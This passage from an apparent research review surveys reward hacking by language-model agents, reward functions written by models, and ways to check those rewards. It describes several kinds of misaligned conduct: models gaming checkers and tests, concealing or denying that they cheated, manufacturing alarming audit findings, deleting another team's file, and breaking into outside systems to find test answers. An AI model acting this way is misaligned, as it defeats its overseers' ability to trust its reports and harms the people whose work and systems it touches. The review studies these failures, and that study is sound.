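| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

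With the original check alone, GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in the GPT-5 family, would have looked like the best. It would have appeared to solve about 77% of the hardest puzzles, when it actually solved 3%, and GPT-5 would have appeared to solve 50%.

None of the models presumably trained without verifiable rewards, such as GPT-4o, took the shortcut. Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained on such rewards take it. The table supports a weaker version of that claim, since OLMo 3 had this training and never took the shortcut either. OLMo 3.1, which had the same training for longer, took it 13 times in 1,000 puzzles. That is not many, but the two OLMo models are still the better comparison because OpenAI does not publish how it trained its models.

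More thinking time also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at low effort and 83 at high effort, although it also solved far more puzzles properly. Across all models, more than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. A model seems to look for a rule first and fall back on a list when it can't find one, which would explain why GPT-5, the best at finding rules, rarely did so.

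GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule: a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1, and so on through the list. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that it wrote the list as a rule because the puzzle asked for one.

The test on finished models cannot show where the behavior came from, so Helff and colleagues also ran a training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one copy using the original check and the other using the stricter check with renamed trains. For the first 250 steps, the first copy's answers scored about the same under either check. The scores then diverged, and by the end its answers scored about 3.5 points higher under the original check, out of a maximum of 10. For the copy trained on the stricter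 check, the gap stayed near zero.

That is strong evidence that the checker caused the shortcuts, because nothing else differed between the two copies. But it is only one pair of runs with a small model on one kind of puzzle, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Someone inspecting the model at step 200 would have found a sound reward and no shortcuts.

### When the agent can reason about its grader

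A language model may exploit a flaw in a checker that is new to it, whereas the boat in CoastRunners found its lagoon by trial and error and learned nothing there that would have been useful in another game. The language model has been trained on text about unit tests, rubrics and reinforcement learning, so it can work out how a new task is likely to be marked and write its answer accordingly. Rogero quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model in training whose program kept running out of time. The model concluded that the tests only called the main function and checked its return value, and decided to return success immediately.

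Such models often know that nobody wants this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they understood what users wanted. Unlike the boat, whose designers had failed to specify the aim, these models pursued the score even though they understood the aim.

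*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from specification gaming, because a model may have learned to skip difficult tests without considering a grader at all, and a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as its grader rewards good behaviour. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that aims to please its grader will usually do the same thing as one that aims to do the task properly.

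To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. Instead, they trained the model further on invented news stories, textbooks and research papers in which the preferences appeared as established fact. In one set of documents, the grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

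$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here f is a feature such as using list comprehensions, G is the grader and D is the other party. The first term is how often the model shows the feature when the grader favours it and the other party doesn't, and the second is how often it does so when their preferences are swapped. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. Comparing the two rates matters because a model that has just read a lot about list comprehensions might use more of them for that reason alone.

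Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On coding tasks, later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones did, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, so later versions had not simply become better at acting on whatever they read.

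The same pattern appeared where honesty was at stake. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| What the documents describe | Early version | Late version |
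|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version's 87% is close to its rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The 9% is more informative, because a model that usually broke its word kept it once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership was pushing it not to. An evaluator who saw only that behaviour might conclude that the model was honest.

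Two checks suggest that the method measures what it should. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to game its rewards, and the model's average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points. Højmark and colleagues also trained copies of the model to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each copy showed the largest gap in favour of the party it had learned to please. The results for o3 are narrower because they come from one training run, the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and none of these versions is the o3 that OpenAI released.

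If models write a separate checker for every task, an agent that learns one loophole at a time has to find each loophole separately, while one that tries to predict what each checker tests can use the same approach on every task. This is one reason why varied training may favour reward-seeking.

Agents can also learn what a grader accepts by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When they knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% among those that saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

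Copying on the same problem is not very surprising, since an agent that sees a cheat learns both that others cheat and how to do it. The results on new problems are more worrying. When agents were given a different problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Rejecting a bad submission evidently isn't enough if other agents can still read it.

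### How often leading models cheat in late 2026

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. The newest OpenAI models cheated very rarely. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports more results from the benchmark, including those of Anthropic's Claude models and the two models that cheated most often.

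| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) tested agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The two companies' models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

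Gaps this wide between models on the same test are unlikely to be due to chance. The exact low figures are less informative, because an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a single scenario in which the model cheats a fifth of the time. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so developers can't train on them, but a model may still recognise that it is in a test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and submitted the code the user wanted.

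Cheating rates were higher on harder tests earlier in the year. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five OpenAI and Anthropic models that had attempted cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated at least once, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The models commonly cheated by searching the internet for a published solution or attacking systems outside the task. The institute attributed much of the cheating to how developers had trained the models, including their alignment training, and not to ability alone.

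The same month, Kouremetis (2026) reported in *Every Model Cheats* on 22 models that each attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. A prompt that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more with anti-cheating instructions than without them. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, perhaps because the prompts mentioned searching.

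Some individual tests had far higher rates. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of a METR programming benchmark in about 80% of its attempts, often by trying to extract the marking criteria from the test software. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to a test. They had also exploited an internal OpenAI system for over two months during training, so some of what they learned there may have earned them reward.

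The studies Rogero lists disagree about whether more capable models game their rewards more often, and the difficulty of the task may explain part of the disagreement. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. But models that never gamed the standard tasks sometimes gamed harder versions, as GPT-5 mini did with the trains. A model with a rate near zero in December may have been given few tasks it could not do.

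## What changes when goals are sentences and their number has no limit

The systems described so far gave different parts of the work to a language model, and they kept different human checks in place.

| System | Who sets the goal | Where the reward comes from | Fixed human check | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka and DrEureka | People | Code by GPT-4 | A fitness score for each task | One score for pouring water ignored the water, and a robot that did well in simulation fell over in reality |
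| Grid-world audit | The games' designers | Code by Claude Haiku, added to the game's own reward | The game's record of wins | Some agents collected small bonuses instead of winning |
| Motif | People | Llama 2's preferences, usually added to the task's reward | The game's score and its test for the oracle | Agents passed the oracle test by hallucinating |
| RLAR | People, through a set of prompts | Graders that GPT-5 chose or wrote | Reference answers and benchmark tests | Translations gained on one measure and lost on another |
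| LMA3 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's verdicts | Tests for 69 goals, beside about 9,000 that the agent discovered | The judge credited some failures, and small deeds got ambitious descriptions |
| OMNI-EPIC | Claude | Code by Claude | None for individual tasks | Some checks would pass a robot that skipped the task |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini | Gemini's scores for videos | None for the tasks that Gemini sets | The judge used in training also graded the improvement |

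Where people set the goal, they usually also kept a measure of success that the model could not alter. A sound measure, such as the one in the grid worlds, exposed the bad rewards, but the faulty measures in the kettle and oracle tasks counted the wrong behaviour as success.

A single faulty check, such as the oracle test, is easy to fix once somebody finds it. But OMNI-EPIC writes a new check for every task, so correcting the check that measured the wrong distance would not fix the one about dominoes.

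Most known cases of an agent using an exploit come from the upper rows. That would be true even if exploits were more common in the lower rows, because researchers need a trustworthy measure of success to recognise an exploit.

### Why researchers want goals in words

Before language models, agents that set their own goals mostly tried to reproduce a sensory input, such as a target image, and their new goals resembled events they had already seen. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) argued that language would let agents represent more abstract goals and imagine ones beyond their experience. For a goal as abstract as "sort objects by size", which covers endless arrangements of objects, engineers previously had to write a special goal format and reward function. Agents that learn from sentences can also recombine them into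 new goals, as IMAGINE did, and can often carry out those goals without further training. Colas and colleagues also expected such agents to absorb human norms, values and customs, which no agent could learn in isolation.

Recombination also makes the number of goals grow rapidly. Ten verbs and twenty objects give 200 simple goals. There are then 40,000 goals of the form "do this, then that", and 8 million with three steps. A person who needed five minutes to compare a goal with its reward would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, to check 10,000 goals.

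Recombining the words of a goal can produce a new goal that the original reward does not fit. Colas and colleagues point out that feeding a cat resembles feeding a plant only roughly, in that both involve bringing supplies. A success check copied from the plant to the cat might count bringing only water as feeding the cat.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

It would help if some proxies were safe however hard an agent optimised them, because nobody would need to inspect those. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

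$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if changing from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same value when one has a higher true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is unhackable. Leaving out the kitchen loses information, but a worse result never earns a higher reward. If the owner rewards only the attic, a clean attic (worth 1 to the owner) earns more than a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2), so the proxy is hackable.

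Small differences in value matter too. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy is safe here, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

In these examples, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, even the proxy that omits only the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. One that cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

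The main theorem generalises this. Suppose a set of policies contains one whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. Then two reward functions are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of all policies that are close to the best under the proxy, so the result still holds when incompetent agents are ignored.

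The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where F is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. If these numbers are the coordinates of a point, each policy has a place on a map, and each reward function defines a direction that counts as uphill. When two rewards have different uphill directions, there is always a small step that goes up for one and down for the other. Potential-based shaping escapes the problem because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

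Skalse and colleagues prove that a safe proxy with a different ranking always exists for a finite list of policies. But training adjusts a neural network's action probabilities by tiny amounts, so it can reach a great many policies.

Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and they call their own definition arguably too strict. The theorem counts any disagreement between the rewards, however small, even if it is harmless or training is unlikely to find it. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on washing dishes and well on what people value, but they observe that no robot is likely to find that policy by chance.

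Still, the theorem implies that a goal written as a sentence is not safe just because it is narrow. "Push the cube into the zone" covers very little of what people care about. If the true reward covers everything they care about, a reward for the cube alone ranks policies differently and is therefore hackable. For example, a robot that knocks over a child on its way to the zone gets the same reward as one that avoids the child.

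### A separate proxy for every goal

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) introduced the definition with a baseline mentioned in the first section. Under this definition, a reward function counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that a base policy, such as typical human driving, encounters. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, since a proxy can disagree with the true reward in places and still lead to an improvement over the base policy.

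Liu and colleagues derived a guarantee from this approach. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let p be how far the trained policy's average proxy reward exceeds the base policy's, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$$

where χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the trained policy's proxy reward is 2 standard deviations higher. If χ² is 4, the smallest value that allows such a gain, the true reward must rise by at least 1.8. If χ² is 20, the guaranteed gain is only 0.06, and if χ² is 40, the true reward could fall by 0.8. The guarantee also requires that the trained policy never enters a situation that the base policy never enters. The proxy can be arbitrarily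 wrong there, because the correlation does not cover those situations.

Open-ended learning deliberately takes agents into such situations. When a model has just invented a goal, nobody has a base policy for it or a record of how people would pursue it. OMNI-EPIC starts each robot from the policy for the most similar task it has learned. That policy could serve as the base, but the only evidence that it is good is an earlier check that a model also wrote.

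With enough goals, some of the checks will almost certainly be faulty. If 99% of checks are sound, 10,000 goals will have about 100 faulty checks. If each check independently has a 99.99% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is faulty is still about 63%. A few faulty checks would do little harm if the agent practised every goal equally often, but most systems favour some goals over others.

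### How a curriculum collects faulty checks

Suppose a system has 10,000 goals, and 1% of them have a check that passes whatever the agent does, so their measured success is 100%. If the curriculum keeps the 500 goals with the highest measured success, and fewer than 400 sound goals also reach 100%, it keeps all 100 faulty goals. The share of faulty goals then rises from 1% to 20%.

The share grows as the selection gets stricter, again as long as few sound goals have perfect scores:

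| Goals kept | Faulty goals among them | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% |

The problem compounds if the system makes new goals by varying the ones it kept. Suppose it writes 20 variations of each of the 500, that half the variations of a faulty goal inherit the fault, and that 1% of the others have a new one. The next set of 10,000 then contains about 1,090 faulty goals. If the system again keeps the best 500 and few sound goals have perfect scores, nearly all of the training will use checks that always pass. The inheritance rate is invented, but inheritance is plausible. OMNI-EPIC, for instance, gives Claude the programs of similar tasks as examples when asking it to write a new one.

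No system in the table selects goals this crudely, but OMNI-EPIC and LMA3 both favour goals with high measured success to some degree. OMNI-EPIC marks a task as learned when its check passes, and LMA3 builds new goals from goals the agent has supposedly reached.

A curriculum based on learning progress avoids the problem in this form. A check that always passes gives the same success rate in every period, so measured progress is zero and the goal gets no further practice. The exception is a brief burst of practice if the system first assumed the goal was hard. Keeping only goals of medium difficulty (for example, those with success rates between 20% and 80%) also excludes goals that always pass. Choosing goals at random keeps the faulty ones at 1% of those chosen, but wastes practice on goals that are impossible or already mastered.

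Group relative policy optimisation has a similar protection. If the check passes every answer to a prompt, no answer scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

None of this protects against a check that passes only once the agent has learned a trick. Measured success then starts low and climbs as the agent masters the trick, as it would for a sound goal. It may climb faster, since tricks are often easier than the task. Suppose success rates are rising by 60 percentage points per period on 100 goals with such checks, by 5 points on 1,000 sound goals, and not at all on the rest. If practice is proportional to progress, the 100 goals get 55% of it. Their share falls to zero only after the agent has mastered the tricks.

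Erratic judges cause a different problem. If a judge's verdicts on a goal are no better than coin tosses, and the system measures success over periods of ten attempts, the measured rate will change by about 18 percentage points on average between periods. A curriculum that counts any change as progress will keep returning to that goal. With 100 attempts per period, the average change is still about 6 points. MAGELLAN should suffer less from this because it predicts success from many similar goals together.

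### Strategies that pay on every goal

Training also selects among the agent's habits. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to explain how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Their population consists of a model's possible answers. A trait is anything one can score in an answer, such as flattery, and ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that is visible in the answer itself, the average level T changes by

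$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where s is an answer's score for the trait. The trait therefore spreads whenever the answers that show it tend to gain probability, even if the reward takes no account of the trait.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain some habit, and 90% of those answers earn the reward, compared with 60% of the others. If a training step scales each answer's probability in proportion to its average reward, the habit's share rises from 20% to about 27%. The increase is the same whether the habit helped earn the reward or merely appeared alongside whatever did.

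Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that the reward ignored became more common when it was positively correlated with answer quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt suggested an answer, and the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The equation closely predicted how training changed the rate at which the model adopted wrong suggestions. This is good evidence that the equation can track a trait in a small model over 100 training steps. But it relies on measurements taken during training, so it is better at explaining how a habit spreads than at forecasting whether it will.

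If each of thousands of goals has its own check, a habit spreads most easily when it earns reward on many of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces the Trait Selection Decomposition framework, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. As in the previous section, a reward-seeking model is one that works out what its grader will reward and acts on that.

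Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose the agent has a million attempts. With 10 goals, it has 100,000 attempts at each, enough to learn a separate method for every one. With 10,000 goals, it has only 100 attempts at each, but it can still use all million to practice a strategy that applies to every goal.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, describes when reward-seeking wins out over other approaches. It divides an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each approach has its own skill level and learning speed, and practice in one environment can improve performance in others. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more effective or improves fast enough to catch up. With more environments, it can win from a lower starting frequency if it is more effective on average and carries over to new environments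 at least as well as specialised skills do.

The toy model makes several assumptions that its author calls unrealistic, including that learning to do a task directly does not help an agent that reasons about reward. One reader argued that the model should account for the effort each skill takes, because reasoning about the grader may not be worth the effort if the agent must learn the task anyway. Another noted that arithmetic also works across many environments but is not reward-seeking. Varied training therefore favours general strategies of all kinds, including the ones developers want.

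Evidence from trained models is mixed. Alexander Meinke, who co-wrote the framework, thinks the matter is largely settled. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), he writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, and cites the break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that training had surely not rewarded that particular act, so the models must have derived it from a general pursuit of reward. However, the models had earlier exploited an OpenAI system during training, which may have given them more practice at similar acts than he assumes.

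However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) ran Apollo and OpenAI's contrastive-belief experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, which would fit the framework, but the effect may also depend on something particular to o3. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that training could favour, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

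### The chess test

A goal written as a sentence can also have more than one reasonable meaning. In November 2026, Hoang repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine in which a model plays one game of chess (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). Hoang told GPT-6 Astra in the prompt that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Only a win would score. Astra moved the pieces by running a program, and Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, was available on the same machine. The prompt did not mention the engine or prohibit its use.

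Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never mentioned doing so in its final answer. It won 19 and drew one. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. In five games with the definition, Astra read the file first, never used the engine, and lost every time. If the definition had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 53,000 chance that the five games without the engine were exactly the five with the definition.

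To find out how little text was enough, Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each and gave the five most promising ones ten fresh games:

| Change to the prompt | Games with engine use |
|---|---|
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability", no file | 1 of 10 |
| File: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| File: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| File: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
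| File: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The fresh games matter because a version that did well in three games may only have been lucky. But with ten games per version, the differences are too small to show which wording is best.

Hoang argues that the original prompt was ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so "your ability" could reasonably include the tools available to it, just as an accountant's ability includes using a spreadsheet. The rest of the prompt supports this reading, because only a win against the best algorithms counts, and a language model is unlikely to manage that without an engine.

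The case against Astra is that a test of chess ability normally requires the player to choose the moves, and Hoang accepts that the original prompt reasonably implies this. Someone who used an engine in a chess exam could not excuse it by saying that nobody had forbidden it. Astra also left the engine out of its report. This counts against it to some extent, since a player who thought the engine was allowed would have no reason to leave it out. But the prompt did not ask how Astra had played, so the omission may have been innocent.

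This was specification gaming if the tester wanted to know how well Astra plays by itself, because Astra scored well but failed the intended task. That is true however Astra interpreted the prompt, just as the boat in CoastRunners was gaming its reward whether or not it understood the race. Whether Astra's interpretation was fair is a separate question, which determines what needs to be fixed. Rewording the prompt is enough if Astra misread an ambiguous phrase, but if it knew what the tester wanted and took the points anyway, it would still tend to game other prompts after this one was reworded.

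Hoang's results do not show why Astra stopped using the engine after it was given the definition. Astra may have learned something from the definition that it had not inferred. Or the definition may have signalled that the grader cared about engine use, in which case a reward-seeking model would stop too. Astra followed the definition and lost, although only a win would score, which is some evidence for the first, innocent explanation. But a reward-seeking model might do the same if it expected the tester to disqualify wins with an engine. The contrastive-belief method could help distinguish these explanations.

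Brendan Long replied to Hoang that finding a wording that works does not make such a model safe to use, because a user has to know beforehand that the model will do what was meant. A tester can instead try every phrasing of a wish and see which one succeeds. The objection grows stronger as the number of goals increases. Hoang's search took 123 games for one sentence, before the final comparison. At that rate, 10,000 goals would need 1.23 million trial runs, and someone would still have to decide which results matched the intention.

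If a model wrote the goal, there may be nobody to ask what it was supposed to mean. The chess tester can say whether engines were allowed, but when ChatGPT proposes a goal to LMA3's agent, training relies on the judge's interpretation of it.

### Unstated constraints and shared blind spots

Language models correctly supply many of the details that people leave out of a description, whereas a hand-written reward contains only what its designer remembered to include. This is the best argument for letting models write goals and rewards. In OMNI-EPIC, Claude lengthened the segments of a bridge when following the description exactly would have left a gap. GPT-4 turned a request for steady walking into a reward that fell to zero if a joint passed its limit. Astra changed its whole approach to chess when the prompt said "own reasoning" instead of "ability".

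Whether a model fills these gaps well enough depends on how hard the agent optimises the resulting reward. A model that writes sensible rewards 99 times in 100 is useful to an engineer who reads each one. If nobody reads them, training will push agents to exploit the flaw in the hundredth, and some curricula will have agents practise on that reward more than on the others.

As with LMA3's double check, having models check one another helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of the rewards a model writes are faulty. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, it might miss 10% of those faults, so 1% of all the rewards would be faulty and pass inspection. If the judge is the same model, it might misread the task in the same way and miss 60% of the faults, which raises the figure to 6%. The agent may also be a copy of that model, in which case it tends to write what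 it would find convincing, and the judge would find it convincing too.

Shared assumptions also help, because an agent that gives "tidy" the same meaning as the goal's author does is less likely to misinterpret the goal. But agreement among the models does not show that they agree with people. If all three interpret a tidy kitchen as one with an empty worktop, the agent will clear away the letters, the judge will approve, and no disagreement between them will reveal the mistake.

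In an extreme case, the agent and the judge are one network. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model on 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself and about moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. Training rewarded the rating only for being a valid number, so it did not directly teach the model to give itself high marks. The 60 runs differed only in their random seeds and in which of two rating questions they used, yet they produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, and one wrote strings of hyphenated words. Another learned to say that its answer was "complete and well-structured" and deserved full marks, which is a very pure form of gaming. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and a two-billion-parameter model without criteria is very different from SIMA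 2's judge, which has a rubric. Still, the runs show how far judgement can drift when the agent and judge share a network and nothing outside it corrects them.

If people cannot inspect every goal, they can train a model to do it, but that model needs a reward too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it according to how concerning its findings were, then tried a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a behaviour. Haiku gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or reporting conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, but Haiku's rate of false alarms stayed low only when the training included some harmless models.

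## Ways to check a reward that a model wrote

A model that misread a task is likely to misread it again when it checks the reward, so a useful check brings in information from outside the model. The methods below start with one that adds almost no outside information and end with inspection by people.

### Metrics from the same model

Eureka needs a fitness score written by a person. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system meant to work without one. It starts from a written description of the robot and a one-line objective. A language model writes eight reward programs, and LEARN-Opt trains an agent on each and records the agent's movements as a table of numbers. The model then proposes a metric for the task, writes code to compute it, and writes a rule for ranking the agents. It does this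 three times, and LEARN-Opt combines the three rankings by vote to choose the best program. The model then tries to improve that program over five rounds.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran the whole procedure ten times on each of five simulated tasks. To test the final rewards, they trained new agents on them and scored the agents with metrics they had written themselves.

| Task and measure | Hand-written reward | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
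|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hover at a point (distance, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged "ant" (speed) | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Open a drawer (share of steps with it open) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average run did worse than the hand-written reward on every task, while the best of ten runs did better on four. But Cardenoso and Caarls used their own metrics to find the best run. LEARN-Opt is intended for users without such metrics, who would have no trusted way to choose among the ten programs.

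They also tried giving the system their metrics from the start. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and its runs became much more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 2.50 to 0.41. Hovering improved too, but results for the humanoid and the drawer hardly changed, and pole balancing got worse.

The vote reduces random errors. If each of the three rankings picks a bad program 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong only about 10% of the time. But all three metrics come from the same model and the same description, so they can share errors. For example, if the description specifies speed but not posture, all three may favour a robot that hops.

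### Pictures of the trained robot

Very different failures can produce the same success rate. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that should walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. A robot trained on a reward from Eureka got the package there by throwing it. Eureka's feedback consisted of numbers, which did not distinguish throwing from pushing.

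Reward Design Agent also uses images to check a reward. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a term for each. After a policy is trained on that reward, GPT-5 examines images from three attempts alongside the values of the reward terms, and marks each subtask as done, partly done or failed. The system keeps the reward program with the highest average mark. GPT-5 then rewords the subtask that caused the most trouble and revises the reward to match.

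In one round, the robot moved the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and changed the subtask to require both palms on the box. It also multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with the torso no longer earned much reward. The robot's success rate had already reached 100%, so a search guided only by that rate would have had nothing left to improve. A separate 0-to-1 rating of how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

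However, the instruction did not mention hands, and a robot that leans on a box does maintain contact with it. GPT-5 was guessing when it added this requirement, though most people would probably want it.

| Tasks | Instruction rating: Reward Design Agent | Instruction rating: Eureka | Success: Reward Design Agent | Success: Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
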